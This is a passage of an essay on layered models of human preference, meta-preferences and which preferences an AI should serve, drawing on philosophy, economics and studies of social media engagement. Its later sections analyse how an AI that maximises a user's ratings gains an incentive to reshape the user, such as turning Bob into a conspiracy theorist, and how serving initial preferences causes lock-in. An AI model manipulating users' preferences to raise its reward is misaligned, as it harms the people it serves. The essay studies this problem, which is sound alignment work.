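# Layered models of human preference and the justification of meta-preferences

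## Which of a person's preferences should an AI serve?

AI alignment is research on making AI systems act as people want them to. This is harder because one person's preferences can conflict. The same person can crave a cigarette, plan to quit, think of herself as an athlete and wish that the craving did not affect what she does. Layered models of preference represent these as separate sets of preferences held at the same time. Some alignment proposals build on these models and impose higher-level requirements on what an AI may do, for example that the person's layers should not diverge too much or that she should approve of the result on reflection. Philosophers and economists wrote about people's preferences over their own preferences decades before AI researchers took up the idea.

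Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, illustrate the difficulty with a user, Alice, who has health problems. She asks her AI assistant to help her be healthier, and tells it to refuse any request for unhealthy food that she makes in future. Some time later she asks it to disregard all that and help her order fast food. Refusing would honour her earlier instruction, at the price of overriding an adult who is saying plainly what she wants for dinner. Placing the order would respect her present wish and do exactly what she asked the assistant never to do. (In a harder version, the assistant itself has soothed away her worries about her health. Here she changes her mind unaided.)

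The same choice comes up beyond food. *Why human-AI relationships need socioaffective alignment* (2025) raises it for AI companions, which could cater to a user's immediate preferences or challenge them for her long-term benefit. Carroll and colleagues ask more generally which preferences, or which combination of them, an AI should optimise when a person's preferences change over time.

### Choices, ratings and the two Alices

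Philosophers usually understand a preference as a subjective comparative evaluation, the definition adopted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006). Alice prefers a burger to a salad if she ranks the burger higher, which doesn't imply that it is better in some impersonal sense. *Recognising the importance of preference change* (Franklin, Ashton and colleagues, 2022) defines a preference more broadly, as any mental process, reflective or automatic, that brings about a liking or disliking for something. This definition usefully includes habits and cravings, but liking a single thing is closer to what psychologists call a desire, and Franklin and colleagues themselves suggest that a preference can be treated as a comparison between desires. It seems best to require a comparison but let any mental process produce it, so that a craving counts as a preference if it puts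 the burger above the salad. A first-order preference is then a preference between things in the world, such as these two meals.

A layered model needs a loose sense of "preference", in which Alice can rank the burger first for taste and the salad first for health at the same time. Some economists use the word more strictly, for a ranking that takes in everything the person considers relevant and therefore determines what she chooses, except when she makes a mistake. In that sense, Alice has a single preference at dinner time, the one she acts on, and no other preference for it to conflict with.

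The two usual ways to find out what someone prefers are to infer it from their choices (revealed preference) and to ask them (stated preference). In 1938 the economist Paul Samuelson proposed defining preferences by choices, without reference to mental states, but economists have largely not followed him that far, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Most now seem to treat preferences as mental states and choices as evidence of them. Commercial recommender systems rely heavily on choices. Franklin and colleagues report that platforms have widely abandoned systems that use people's ratings, because ratings predict behaviour less well.

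But predicting what Alice will do is different from working out what she wants. In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) describe a party guest who eats nearly a whole bowl of potato chips, more or less without noticing. The host can't be sure whether to refill the bowl, because the guest may love chips or may be hoping the host will move the bowl away, even while reaching for another handful. If the bowl held salad, refilling it would probably be fine. The same problem arises in their model of an online platform, where each item has some probability *p* of appealing to the user's impulsive "system 1", in which case the user moves straight on to the next item. Otherwise the forward-looking "system 2" decides whether to stay. If *p* is zero, longer sessions mean happier users. If *p* is above zero, a longer session may mean that the content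 improved or that impulse took over more of the decisions, and even a platform that cares only about its users' welfare can mistake more impulsive use for better content.

Kleinberg and colleagues then treat system 2's preferences as the person's "actual" ones. They present this as a perspective they adopt, and acknowledge that one could instead say the person has two inconsistent sets of preferences. The assumption looks harmless for chips. In Alice's case, it implies that the assistant should refuse her order, at least if her health plan belongs to system 2 and her order to system 1, but no record of what she eats could establish that. Franklin and colleagues cite a more general formal result from Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), which shows that without normative assumptions, an observer cannot learn both what someone prefers and how rational she is from her behaviour. Alice's burger order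 is equally consistent with wanting burgers and acting rationally or wanting to be healthy and acting irrationally.

Asking Alice what she wants is of limited help. She has already told the assistant twice, and she may rate the meal differently with the burger in her hand than after her next blood test. Choosing when to ask her therefore in effect chooses which of her preferences to serve. Carroll and colleagues write θ for a person's cognitive state, meaning everything about her that affects how she evaluates what the AI does, and give each θ its own reward function, a numerical score for outcomes. A policy is a rule that tells the AI what to do in each situation. They call a case normatively ambiguous if no single policy scores best by all the reward functions that the person could come to have. Alice's case is ambiguous if her earlier state scores a refusal highest and her later state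 scores an order highest. Their analysis assumes, unrealistically, that the AI knows all these reward functions perfectly. As they observe, this assumption strengthens the conclusion, because it shows that even complete knowledge of Alice's reward functions would not settle which one to serve.

Alice's reason for changing her mind would still matter a good deal. *The Privacy Paradox Is a Misnomer* (2026), which is mainly about personal data, contrasts people who face temptation with people who face uncertainty. Someone who foresees temptation gains by binding herself in advance, for example by keeping no junk food at home or leaving her credit cards behind when she goes to a casino. Someone whose circumstances are uncertain gains from flexibility, because she can respond to what she learns. If Alice is tired and walking past a burger bar, she is facing temptation, and her original instruction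 was a sensible precaution. If her doctor has just told her the diagnosis was wrong, she is responding to new information, and a refusal would hold her to a decision she made on worse information. Her message to the assistant could be word for word the same in both cases, so it would be reasonable for the assistant to ask why she has changed her mind.

But suppose she faces no particular temptation and has learned nothing new. She has thought about it and decided that she would rather eat what she likes and accept the risk. Then there may be nothing more to discover about what she wants, and the remaining question is which of her wishes has authority.

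### Preferences about preferences

People often have their own views about which of their preferences an AI should serve. Franklin and colleagues observe that a person's preferences can conflict, and that she will also have preferences about which should win out and what may be sacrificed for it. They call these meta-preferences, or second-order preferences. Their example is someone who has racist instincts and wants not to have them. They define preference broadly enough to include automatic dislikes, so the wish to be rid of these instincts is a preference about a preference. Measuring how strongly the instincts move her would not reveal that wish.

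The word "meta-preference" covers several kinds of wish, and a person can have one kind without another. In a follow-up paper, *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*, Ashton and Franklin (2022) describe a guilty pleasure, in which a person enjoys a film and wishes that she didn't. They add that having a guilty pleasure does not imply wanting to lose it in future. They use a separate term, "conative preferences", for preferences about what one's future preferences will be. For example, one of them dislikes mushrooms and would like to like them, so as not to miss out on the cooking. Alice's first request is different again, because she asks only that her craving for burgers should not decide what she eats. She may not mind having the craving. For convenience, "meta-preference" here covers all of these cases and means a person's own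 preference about which preferences to have, act on or be guided by.

Following Alice's meta-preferences may not settle which of her two requests the assistant should obey. Ashton and Franklin think meta-preferences are more stable than other preferences. A fast-food restaurant may change what someone wants to eat right now without changing her meta-preference for being healthy, though something as large as a chronic illness can change the meta-preference too. On this view, Alice's first request expresses a settled view and her second a passing want, so the assistant should refuse the second. But the second request also contains a meta-preference, because Alice asks the assistant to disregard her earlier instruction and follow tonight's preference instead. If she means it, she has expressed conflicting meta-preferences at two different times, and the assistant must again choose between the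 earlier and the later one.

Franklin and colleagues add in a footnote that a weak meta-preference should not automatically override a strong first-order preference. Alice, for example, might love burgers and feel only vaguely that she ought to eat better. Deferring to meta-preferences also gives a system that aims to make users compliant another way to influence them. Ashton and Franklin concede that a recommender could try to change its users' meta-preferences and so change their other preferences with apparent permission. They leave open how easy that would be.

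People also have preferences about how their preferences form and change. Franklin and colleagues call these preference-change preferences, and hold that a good outcome does not justify every way of reaching it. Alice might be glad to lose her taste for fast food by learning to cook, but object if subliminal messages had the same effect. Franklin and colleagues cite a legal counterpart in the draft of the European Union's AI Act, which prohibited subliminal techniques that materially distort a person's behaviour and cause harm.

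### One word for two things

In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran (2026) propose that alignment should govern how AI systems influence the development of people's preferences. They take the word "meta-preference" from Franklin and colleagues but use it differently, to mean a constraint on which policies an AI may follow while it tries to improve a person's well-being. A designer could impose such a constraint on Alice's assistant without knowing anything about Alice.

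The way a person wants an AI to influence her can conflict with constraints on that influence. Suppose Alice asks her assistant to break her liking for fast food within a week, using whatever persuasion works. Her request expresses a meta-preference and a very permissive preference-change preference, but a constraint on how fast an AI may shift someone's preferences could forbid the assistant to comply. Similarly, a constraint against making her beliefs about nutrition less accurate would bind the assistant even if she did not care whether those beliefs were true. Confusingly, Carroll and colleagues use "meta-preferences" for a person's preferences about AI influence, which is closest to what Franklin and colleagues call preference-change preferences.

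The label matters because calling a constraint a preference suggests that the user already wants it. An argument for following Alice's own meta-preference can appeal to what she wants, but an argument for a constraint she never chose needs another basis, possibly meta-preferences that most people share, if there are any. From here on, the terms have the meanings given below, even where Kanwal and Tran use different wording.

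| Term | Meaning | In Alice's case |
|---|---|---|
| First-order preference | A preference between things in the world | A burger over a salad |
| Meta-preference | A person's own preference about which preferences to have, act on or be guided by | Wanting her health plan to beat tonight's craving |
| Preference-change preference | A preference about the process by which one's preferences form or change | Accepting a dietitian's arguments but no hidden advertising |
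| Meta-level constraint | A rule limiting how an AI may serve or change a person's preferences, whoever chose the rule | A cap on how fast the assistant may alter her tastes |

A meta-level constraint can also express a meta-preference, because the definition does not specify who chose the rule. If the assistant adopts Alice's first request as a standing rule, that rule is a meta-level constraint that also expresses her meta-preference.

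### The requirements and the two questions about them

Kanwal and Tran propose five meta-level constraints. Several apply to a whole trajectory, the sequence of world states, preferences, beliefs and AI actions over a period.

- Inner coherence: conflict between the person's layers of preference, such as Alice's craving and her health plan, must not build up beyond a set limit.
- Reflective endorsement: looking back from the end of the period, the person must not be too dissatisfied with how things went. (Other versions ask for her approval now, or for the approval that she would give under ideal conditions.)
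- Bounded influence: the AI may shift her preferences only so far and so fast, relative to a baseline such as the course they would have taken with no AI involved.
- Epistemic integrity: the AI must not worsen factual errors in the beliefs on which her preferences depend.
- Empowerment under uncertainty: the less certain the AI is about what she wants, the more it should preserve her ability to shape her own future.

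These can disagree about Alice's dinner. If she would be thankful next month that the assistant refused, reflective endorsement in hindsight favours refusing. Empowerment under uncertainty gives at least some support to letting her decide, because her two requests are good evidence that the assistant does not know what she wants.

What could justify imposing requirements like these on an AI, and on the people it serves, when some of those people hold no corresponding meta-preference? And is any one set of requirements uniquely correct? Kanwal and Tran say theirs is not, and describe it as one possible set that reflects "empirically motivated normative choices". If they are right, two careful designers could build assistants that respond differently to Alice's second request without either making a mistake.

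## What a layer of preference is, and why a higher one might count for more

Alice's plan to eat better seems to rank above her craving for a burger, but "above" could mean several things. The plan might be a preference about the craving, it might cover a longer period, or it might concern something more abstract than one meal, such as health. Philosophers have mostly sorted preferences by order, meaning whether one preference is about another, while economists have mostly sorted them by time horizon. Kanwal and Tran's layers run mainly from concrete to abstract. These ways of sorting often give the same answer, so they are easy to confuse, but a reason to trust long-term plans isn't necessarily a reason to trust abstract values.

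### Desires about desires

The best-known account of order is Harry Frankfurt's, in *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971). His second-order desires are one kind of meta-preference: desires to have, or to be rid of, a first-order desire such as the desire to smoke. Frankfurt calls the desire that actually produces a person's action her will, and says that she has a second-order volition when she wants a particular desire to be her will. (Sider, in *Frankfurt’s Compatibilism*, gives a one-page summary of these terms.)

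One can have a second-order desire without a second-order volition. Frankfurt imagines a doctor who treats drug addicts and wants to feel their craving so that he can understand them better, but doesn't want the craving to make him take the drug. Alice's first request to her assistant expresses a second-order volition, because she asks that her craving not decide what she eats.

Frankfurt's main example is an unwilling addict, who wants the drug, also wants to refrain, and wants to act on the desire to refrain. He takes the drug anyway. Frankfurt contrasts him with a "wanton", who may have the same two first-order desires but doesn't care which one he acts on. The two addicts could behave identically, but Frankfurt thinks only the unwilling addict can truthfully say that the craving moves him against his will, because he has taken sides in the conflict.

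Richard Jeffrey's *Preference among Preferences* (1974) showed that preferences about preferences fit into ordinary decision theory. In Jeffrey's version of the theory, people rank propositions, which describe ways the world might be. "I prefer smoking to abstaining" is a proposition, so it can appear in the ranking too. A smoker can rank smoking above abstaining and also rank preferring to abstain above preferring to smoke. This is consistent because the two comparisons concern different propositions. A preference about a preference is therefore one more entry in the same ranking, and the formalism gives it no special weight.

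In *Rational Fools* (1977), Amartya Sen proposes ranking a person's preference rankings themselves. He objects to economists using a single ordering to represent all of a person's interests, welfare and choices. In his example, one ranking reflects a person's welfare, another her narrow interests without sympathy for other people, and another the choices she actually makes. A meta-ranking orders these, for instance by how moral each would be as a guide to action, and some other ranking may come out above all three. Alice could rank meals by taste, by health and by price, and then judge that the health ranking is the best one to live by. Unlike a second-order volition, this judgement does not require her to want the health ranking to move her.

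### Planners, doers and menus

Richard Thaler and Hersh Shefrin, in *An Economic Theory of Self-Control* (1981), compare a person to a firm. A planner cares about the person's whole life, while a series of doers, one for each period, care only about the present. The planner can change the doers' incentives or restrict their options, as when someone joins a pension scheme that takes the money before she can spend it. The planner counts as higher because it considers how the doers fare over a lifetime. It doesn't judge which desires are worthy.

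Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer, in *Temptation and Self-Control* (2001), manage without a second self. Their model has a single person who chooses twice, first a menu and later an item from that menu. She values a menu *A* as follows:

*U*(*A*) = max over *x* in *A* of [*u*(*x*) + *v*(*x*)] − max over *y* in *A* of *v*(*y*)

Here *u* is the item's value to her when nothing else is on the menu, and *v* measures how tempting it is at the moment of choice. She chooses the item with the highest *u* + *v*, a compromise between her plan and her temptations. The formula then subtracts the *v* of the most tempting item available, whether or not she chooses it. With only one item on the menu, *v* is added once and subtracted once, so it cancels and leaves *u*.

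Suppose that for Alice a salad has *u* = 10 and *v* = 0, and a burger has *u* = 4 and *v* = 5.

| Menu | Highest *u* + *v* | Highest *v* | Value of the menu |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salad only | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Salad and burger | 10 (she picks the salad over the burger's 9) | 5 | 5 |
| Burger only | 9 | 5 | 4 |

Alice eats the salad whether or not the burger is on the menu. But resisting the burger lowers her utility by 5, so she would rather go to a restaurant that doesn't serve burgers. The burger makes her worse off even though she doesn't eat it, contrary to the usual assumption that an extra option can't hurt someone who is free to ignore it. If the burger were more tempting, with *v* = 7, its total of 11 would beat the salad's 10 and she would give in. The menu with both would then be worth 11 − 7 = 4, the same as a menu with only the burger. She switches at *v* = 6.

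Alice's salad order alone shows no sign of a conflict, but her choice of restaurant reveals one. The model therefore makes it somewhat easier to infer what people want from what they do, because choices between menus carry information that choices from a menu don't. It doesn't establish that *u* deserves priority over *v*. Economists call *u* "commitment utility" because it represents what the person would choose if she could bind herself in advance, and people can bind themselves to bad plans. Someone who plans to work every weekend and longs to rest would have a high *u* for working and a high *v* for resting, and the formula would treat resting as her temptation.

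### Wants, goals, identity and values

Kanwal and Tran distinguish four layers. Short-term wants are for comfort, pleasure or relief. Instrumental goals are for actions that serve as means to an outcome, and people often change the means while keeping the outcome. Alice might give up jogging for swimming while still aiming to get fit. The identity layer contains longer-lasting commitments, such as Alice's plans, her standards and her sense of herself as an athlete. Values are broad concerns, such as security, achievement and benevolence, that shape many choices without fully determining any of them.

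Kanwal and Tran place Frankfurt's higher-order preferences in the identity layer, one step below values. But a value need not be about any other preference. Someone who values benevolence prefers a world in which people are kinder to each other, and this is a first-order preference, however abstract. So the top layer in their scheme contains many first-order preferences, and the layer beneath it contains second-order ones. The different ways of sorting come apart in more everyday cases too:

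| Preference | About another preference? | Time horizon | Level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wishing that tonight's craving would go away | Yes | Hours | Concrete |
| Wanting to run a particular marathon next year | No | A year | Concrete |
| Caring about kindness | No | Lifelong | Abstract |
| Wanting reason to govern her appetites | Yes | Lifelong | Abstract |

Whether layers are ranked by order or by time horizon matters if an AI is supposed to give more weight to the higher layer. Suppose Alice, after a miserable evening of training, wishes she could stop wanting to run the marathon. Her wish is higher by order because it is about her desire to run, but the desire is higher by time horizon because the wish may be gone by morning. An assistant that ranked by order would have some reason to help her lose interest in running, while one that ranked by time horizon would have some reason to encourage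 her to keep going.

Kanwal and Tran list the question of which layer should take priority among the problems that arise once preferences have layers, but they don't answer it. Their formalism expresses disagreement between layers as a number, and they deliberately leave open how to divide up a person's preferences. That is reasonable in a sketch, but anyone who builds such a system will have to choose a division, and the choice will sometimes determine what the system does.

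### How far the layers diverge in practice

If people's immediate choices nearly always matched their plans and considered judgements, which layer an AI served would hardly matter. Some of the best evidence on whether they match comes from social media, where researchers can record behaviour minute by minute.

Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2021), in *Digital Addiction*, recruited about 2,000 American adults and used an app to track their time on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers. A randomly chosen group could also set a daily time limit for each. Changes to a limit took effect the next day, and in most cases users could not override one on the spot. Although the experiment offered no reward for setting limits, 78 percent of this group set limits that constrained their use and kept them into the final weeks. Over 12 weeks, the group spent 22 minutes a day, or 16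 percent, less on the apps than the control group. On average, participants would give up $4.20 to keep the limits for three weeks. That is hard to explain if each of them had a single stable ranking, because then they could have used their phones less without giving up any money.

*Digital Addiction* is better known for its estimate, from an economic model, that self-control problems cause 31 percent of use, or 48 minutes a day. That is more than twice the 22-minute effect of the limits, and the difference is due to habit. In a separate arm of the experiment, participants received $2.50 for every hour by which they cut their use over three weeks. They used the apps 56 minutes a day less while the payments lasted, 19 minutes less in the next three weeks, and 12 minutes less in the three weeks after that. If using the apps today makes people want them more tomorrow, small lapses add up, and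 the model estimates by how much. That estimate depends on assumptions such as linear demand, so the 22-minute figure is safer.

Participants also differed a great deal. In *Digital addiction*, a later policy brief on the same experiment, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2026) report that about 42 percent did not want to change how much they used their phones. By the model's estimate, self-control problems added less than 10 minutes to daily use for 22 percent of participants and more than 100 minutes for 13 percent. An AI that assumed everyone had a conflict between layers would therefore be wrong about many of its users. The averages may not hold for the general population, because the participants were volunteers in the first months of the pandemic and the surveys guided them in setting limits that matched their ideal use.

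Allcott and colleagues count use as a self-control problem when it exceeds what the person would have chosen for herself in advance. This definition assumes that the earlier, longer view takes priority. The experiment offers some independent support for that assumption, because participants could loosen their limits on any day, effective the next day, and most kept limits that constrained them for weeks. This looks more like a settled view than a burst of good intentions. Still, a participant who wants to spend less time on Instagram need not have any opinion about her desire to use it. The experiment shows a conflict between time horizons, but it does not show whether participants also had second-order desires.

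Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, compared what people engage with and what they say they want. In February 2023 they collected two sets of tweets for each of 806 Twitter users: the first ten that the site's engagement-based algorithm would have shown, and the ten most recent from accounts the user followed. Participants then saw these in random order and said for each whether they wanted to see tweets like it. Earlier experiments at Twitter had found that the algorithm makes people spend more time on the site, but participants rated its selection only 0.06 standard deviations better than the chronological one. They rated its selection of political tweets 0.18 standard deviations worse. The algorithm's selection also contained more anger and more hostility towards political opponents.

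The gap between engagement and stated wishes was real but small for political tweets, and it disappeared or reversed when the researchers looked at all tweets together. The participants were younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users in general, and rating twenty tweets in a survey does not involve deep reflection.

An exploratory analysis in the same study is more relevant to the question of authority. Milli and colleagues re-ranked each person's roughly twenty tweets by her stated wishes and kept the top ten. These tweets were less angry and less partisan than the engagement-based selection, but nearly all of the improvement came from dropping tweets by the reader's political opponents and tweets hostile to her own side. Hostility towards her opponents stayed about the same. This may partly reflect the small pool, about half of which the engagement algorithm had chosen, and people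 might welcome civil tweets from the other side if there were any. Still, the analysis suggests that consulting people's more considered preferences can remove some of the outrage they dislike while leaving the outrage they enjoy.

Brown (2026), in *Recommended Selves*, argues that social media feeds frustrate second-order desires by design, because they rely on behaviour that doesn't reveal those desires. A user who stops scrolling for twelve seconds may like the video, think it a waste of time, or be talking to someone, so inferring his preference from the pause alone will sometimes give the wrong answer. Lerman (2026), in *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms*, gives a reason to expect these errors to favour quick emotional reactions over considered ones. Quick reactions are more frequent and vary less from person to person, so they are easier to predict,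 and a system that learns to predict behaviour will learn mostly about them.

Brown's argument shows that feeds have poor information about second-order desires. That alone doesn't show that feeds systematically frustrate those desires, and the evidence that they do is weaker. The time-limit experiment he cites concerns plans rather than desires about desires, and the overall Twitter ratings are close to neutral. It seems safe to conclude only that systems that learn from engagement serve some people's considered preferences poorly, especially in politics, and get little feedback when they do.

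Brown also points out that second-order desires often form in conversation, which complicates any simple preference for the higher layer. His example is a lawyer who chose her career to please her parents and comes to endorse her wish to be a painter only after a colleague asks whether she always saw herself in law. Feeds can have the same effect, as when a man who sees a lot of content aimed at gay and bisexual people starts to take his own bisexuality more seriously. He might draw the wrong conclusion if the system had shown him that content only because of the neighbourhood he lives in. So an AI that defers to a person's higher-layer preferences may be deferring to preferences it helped to form.

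### Why should the higher layer win?

Most readers of Frankfurt's example side with the part of the addict that wants to quit, but it is hard to say why. Watson (1975), in *Free Agency*, objects that second-order desires are still just desires. A second-order desire adds one more competing desire to the conflict, and its being second-order doesn't explain why it should represent what the person wants. The addict could be a wanton about his second-order desires, having them without caring whether they prevail.

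One might reply that he also has a third-order desire to be guided by the second-order one. But the same doubt applies to the third-order desire and to every desire above it. If each level gets its authority from the one above, no level ever has any. Stopping at some level avoids the regress but requires a reason for stopping there.

Frankfurt answered in the 1971 paper that a person can identify "decisively" with a desire, and that this commitment settles the matter at all the higher levels at once. Adrian Piper finds this arbitrary. She argues that a person can't simply decide whether a question remains open, and that lacking the stamina to examine one's desires further doesn't give authority to the ones already reached.

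In *Identification and Wholeheartedness* (1987), Frankfurt compares this decision to checking a sum. Someone who has checked her arithmetic and is confident that further checks would give the same answer has good reason to stop, even though she could check again. Similarly, a person may stop reflecting because she is wholehearted, meaning that she expects no further conflict to emerge. This seems like an improvement, because she no longer stops out of fatigue. But the analogy is imperfect. Rechecking a sum is useful because it has a correct total, and it isn't obvious what the correct answer would be when Alice asks whether she really wants to be healthy.

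Frankfurt later described wholeheartedness as satisfaction, by which he meant having no active interest in changing one's desires. This stops the regress, because satisfaction in this sense is the absence of a wish for change, not a further desire that needs approval from a higher one. But people can also stop wanting to change because they are exhausted or depressed, or because somebody has worn down their objections. An assistant that spent a year soothing away Alice's worries about her diet could leave her wholehearted about eating burgers. Wholeheartedness alone is therefore a poor test for constraining an AI, and would need a condition on how the person arrived at it.

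Watson instead appeals to the difference between wanting something and valuing it, that is, thinking it good or worthwhile. A squash player who is losing badly may want to smash the racquet into his opponent's face. He sees nothing in favour of doing so, not even a small value that other considerations outweigh. More often people do value what they want, but want it more strongly than they think it deserves, which is probably Alice's situation with burgers. In Watson's account, a value has authority because, unlike a craving, it involves a judgement about what is worth doing.

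This avoids the regress, because Alice can judge that a long and active life is worth having without forming any opinion about her desires. It is also compatible with sorting by abstraction, since the most authoritative attitudes may be first-order ones. Watson notes that a craving can still give her a kind of reason, because leaving it unsatisfied is unpleasant. But this is a reason to get rid of the craving, and eating the burger is only one way to do that. An assistant that treated all of Alice's cravings this way might suggest a walk or an appetite suppressant when she wanted the pleasure of the meal. Watson allows that people value eating partly because they enjoy it, so an assistant guided by Alice's values would have to count that pleasure too.

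Watson later doubted that valuing was enough. In *Free Action and Free Will* (1987), he pointed out that a person may wholeheartedly do something she doesn't judge best, because it is fun or thrilling, without feeling alienated from it. If Alice thinks the salad would be the better choice but orders the burger and fully stands behind her decision, it seems wrong to say she has lost control.

In *Reflection, Planning, and Temporally Extended Agency* (2000) and related papers, Michael Bratman bases authority on plans. A self-governing policy is a general intention about which desires to treat as reasons when deliberating, such as "When I decide what to eat, my cravings don't count." Such a policy is higher-order because it is about desires, but Bratman bases its authority on how it helps to organise a life over time. It connects what Alice decided last year with what she does tonight and what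 she expects of herself next month, and on a broadly Lockean view, connections like these are part of what makes her the same person throughout. The policy therefore has a claim to represent her that a passing desire lacks, whatever the desire is about. Bratman adds that she must be satisfied with the policy, meaning that no other policy of hers challenges it.

This account explains better than its competitors why Alice's first request to her assistant should carry weight, and it also helps determine how the assistant should respond to her second. If she is asking for one exception because she happens to be hungry, her policy stands and the assistant has some reason to refuse. If she has thought it over and given the policy up, the assistant should follow the new one. But she may not know which of these she is doing, since many people abandon a diet through a series of single exceptions.

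### Huckleberry Finn's conscience

In Mark Twain's *Adventures of Huckleberry Finn*, Huck travels down the Mississippi with Jim, who has escaped from slavery. Huck has grown up believing that helping a slave escape is stealing from the owner, and his conscience torments him. He sets out in a canoe to turn Jim in, but when two armed men ask him about the man on his raft, he can't go through with it and tells them the man is white. Afterwards he feels he has done wrong and blames his own weakness. Jonathan Bennett brought the episode into moral philosophy with *The Conscience of Huckleberry Finn* (1974).

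Almost everyone now thinks that Huck's sympathy was better than his principles. But his principles were higher in every sense considered here. They were more abstract and concerned the longer term, and as he paddled out he wanted them to prevail over his feelings for Jim. An assistant that served his higher layer would have helped him hand Jim over.

Frankfurt and Bratman can fairly reply that they were asking a different question. They wanted to know which attitudes speak for a person, and an attitude can do that and still be terrible. Frankfurt could add that Huck isn't wholehearted about either side, and Bratman that Huck gives up his policy soon afterwards, when he resolves to do whatever comes handiest at the time. These replies protect their theories of agency, but anyone using the theories to decide what an AI should do must also show that the preference that speaks for a person is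 the one to serve. Watson's account is more vulnerable because it ties authority to judgements about what is good, and Huck's judgement was the part of him that was mistaken.

In Huck's case someone else's freedom was at stake, so an AI could refuse to help him for Jim's sake, whatever he preferred at any layer. But the same pattern occurs when only the person's own life is at stake. Watson describes a man who believes that his sexual desires are the work of the devil and sees no reason to act on them. His settled convictions condemn his desires completely, and many people would think that the desires are the healthier part of him. Similarly, someone with an eating disorder might tell her assistant to refuse any request for food above a very low limit. Her instruction has the same form as Alice's, and it may express a policy she has lived by for years.

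Nomy Arpaly argues in *Unprincipled Virtue* (2003) that Huck's sympathy was a response to good reasons that he couldn't put into words. He had come to see Jim as a person and a friend, and this moved him even though his principles didn't allow for it. Franklin and colleagues similarly note that people can feel that their true preferences emerge in the more emotional parts of their lives. If Arpaly is right, a preference's authority depends on how well it responds to what matters, and its being higher is only evidence of this. The evidence is often good. Alice, for example, made her health plan with the coming years in mind, and with more information and less hunger than she has during a craving. But the evidence can mislead when the higher preference comes from a bad upbringing, false beliefs or an illness.

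On this view, higher preferences usually deserve extra weight but never automatic priority. Franklin and colleagues' caution about weak meta-preferences supports a similar conclusion for a different reason. It concerns how strong a meta-preference is, so it would apply even to a sensible one.

Weighing preferences by strength requires a way to compare strength across layers. Gul and Pesendorfer's formula adds *u* and *v*, so it assumes that plans and temptations share one scale. Under that assumption, a person's choices between menus can reveal both. Nobody has an equally good method for comparing Alice's craving with her identity as an athlete, let alone with her belief in kindness. A designer could avoid comparing strengths by letting the layers vote, but under simple majority rule two faint preferences could outvote an intense one.

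## Turning layers into constraints on an AI

A designer who can't decide how to weigh Alice's craving against her health plan might instead have the assistant ask Alice to rate each action as it happens, and aim for the highest total. If the assistant can change what Alice likes, it can also raise the total by making her easier to please, so relying only on her own ratings doesn't make the method neutral.

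### When an AI can change the standard

Carroll and colleagues built a model of this problem. They start from the Markov decision process, a standard way to describe a task for an AI. The world is in some state, the AI takes an action, the world moves to a new state, and a fixed reward function scores the step. The AI looks for the policy with the highest expected total over a given number of steps, called the horizon. Their version replaces the fixed reward function with a family of them, one for each cognitive state θ that the person could be in. The AI's actions can affect θ as well as the world:

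(*s*ₜ₊₁, θₜ₊₁) ~ *T*(· | *s*ₜ, θₜ, *a*ₜ)

The next state of the world *s* and the person's next cognitive state θ both depend, with some randomness, on the current states and the AI's action *a*.

Each cognitive state θ supplies a standard for scoring every step, including steps at which the person is in a different state. Two standards can score the steps differently without making a case normatively ambiguous, as long as some policy has the highest expected total score under both.

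In the main example, an AI system can either show Bob conspiracy theories or leave him alone at each step. Showing them puts him in an "influenced" state for the next step, and leaving him alone returns him to his "natural" state. The scores are as follows.

| | Showing him conspiracy theories | Leaving him alone |
|---|---|---|
| Natural Bob's score | −100 | 10 |
| Influenced Bob's score | 100 | −100 |

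Natural Bob wants the system never to show him conspiracy theories, even if he becomes a conspiracy theorist, while Influenced Bob wants it always to show them, even if he stops being one. No policy is best by both standards, so the case is normatively ambiguous.

Suppose the system adds up Bob's ratings as he gives them, starting from his natural state. Over *H* steps, leaving him alone scores 10*H*. Showing him conspiracy theories at every step scores −100 at the first step, while he is still in his natural state, and 100 at each of the remaining *H* − 1 steps. Over two steps, this totals 0, compared with 20 for leaving him alone. Over three steps, it totals 100, compared with 30, and the gap grows by 90 with each further step. So for any horizon longer than two steps, the best policy under this rule is to turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist.

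This can happen without anyone programming the system to spread conspiracy theories. Carroll and colleagues argue that recommender systems come close to following this rule when they use reinforcement learning to maximise engagement over time, because each click reflects the user's state at that moment.

Accepting the result because influenced Bob gains 100 at every step, so that the system perhaps did him a favour, assumes that his 100 means as much as natural Bob's −100. Philosophers and economists dispute whether ratings by a person's different selves are comparable. The ratings also stand for what a system would learn by asking Bob, who may not report them accurately. Natural Bob can't solve the problem by objecting more strongly when the horizon is longer, because if he may inflate his ratings to get his way, so may influenced Bob, and each would keep raising his ratings to outdo the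 other. These objections don't refute someone who thinks that satisfaction at the time is all that matters, but they show that anyone who adds up the ratings takes a side on that question.

### Other choices of judge

The system could instead score every step by the preferences Bob starts with. If he starts in his natural state, it leaves him alone. But if he is already a conspiracy theorist when the system learns his preferences, it will never stop showing him conspiracy theories. If he later returns to his natural state by chance, the best policy under this rule is to draw him back in. Carroll and colleagues call this "reward lock-in". Relearning his preferences from time to time may not help, because if the system has kept him a conspiracy theorist, he will ask to remain one.

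Serving someone's initial preferences can also give an AI a reason to change them. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, Derek wants above all to be a poet, even if it wouldn't make him happy. He isn't pursuing this ambition, but his AI assistant could motivate him to. If he becomes a poet, he will hate it. An assistant that serves his original ambition will push him into poetry and keep him there, even though by then he would score every further step at −10.

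The same approach yields several more rules, which differ in whose standard they use to score each step. The table shows what an AI following each rule would do with Bob if he starts in his natural state.

| Who scores each step | What the AI does | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Bob as he is at that step | Converts him if the horizon exceeds two steps | Rewards making him easier to please |
| Bob as he is at the end | Converts him, even over one step | Ignores every earlier objection |
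| Bob as he is at the start | Leaves him alone | Locks in whatever he starts with |
| Bob as he would have been at that step without the AI | Leaves him alone | Gives up on helping him do better than that |
| Bob as he is now, looking only one step ahead | Leaves him alone | Would keep feeding him theories if he already believed them |
| One version of Bob that the designer selects | Depends on the selection | The designer must say which Bob is right |

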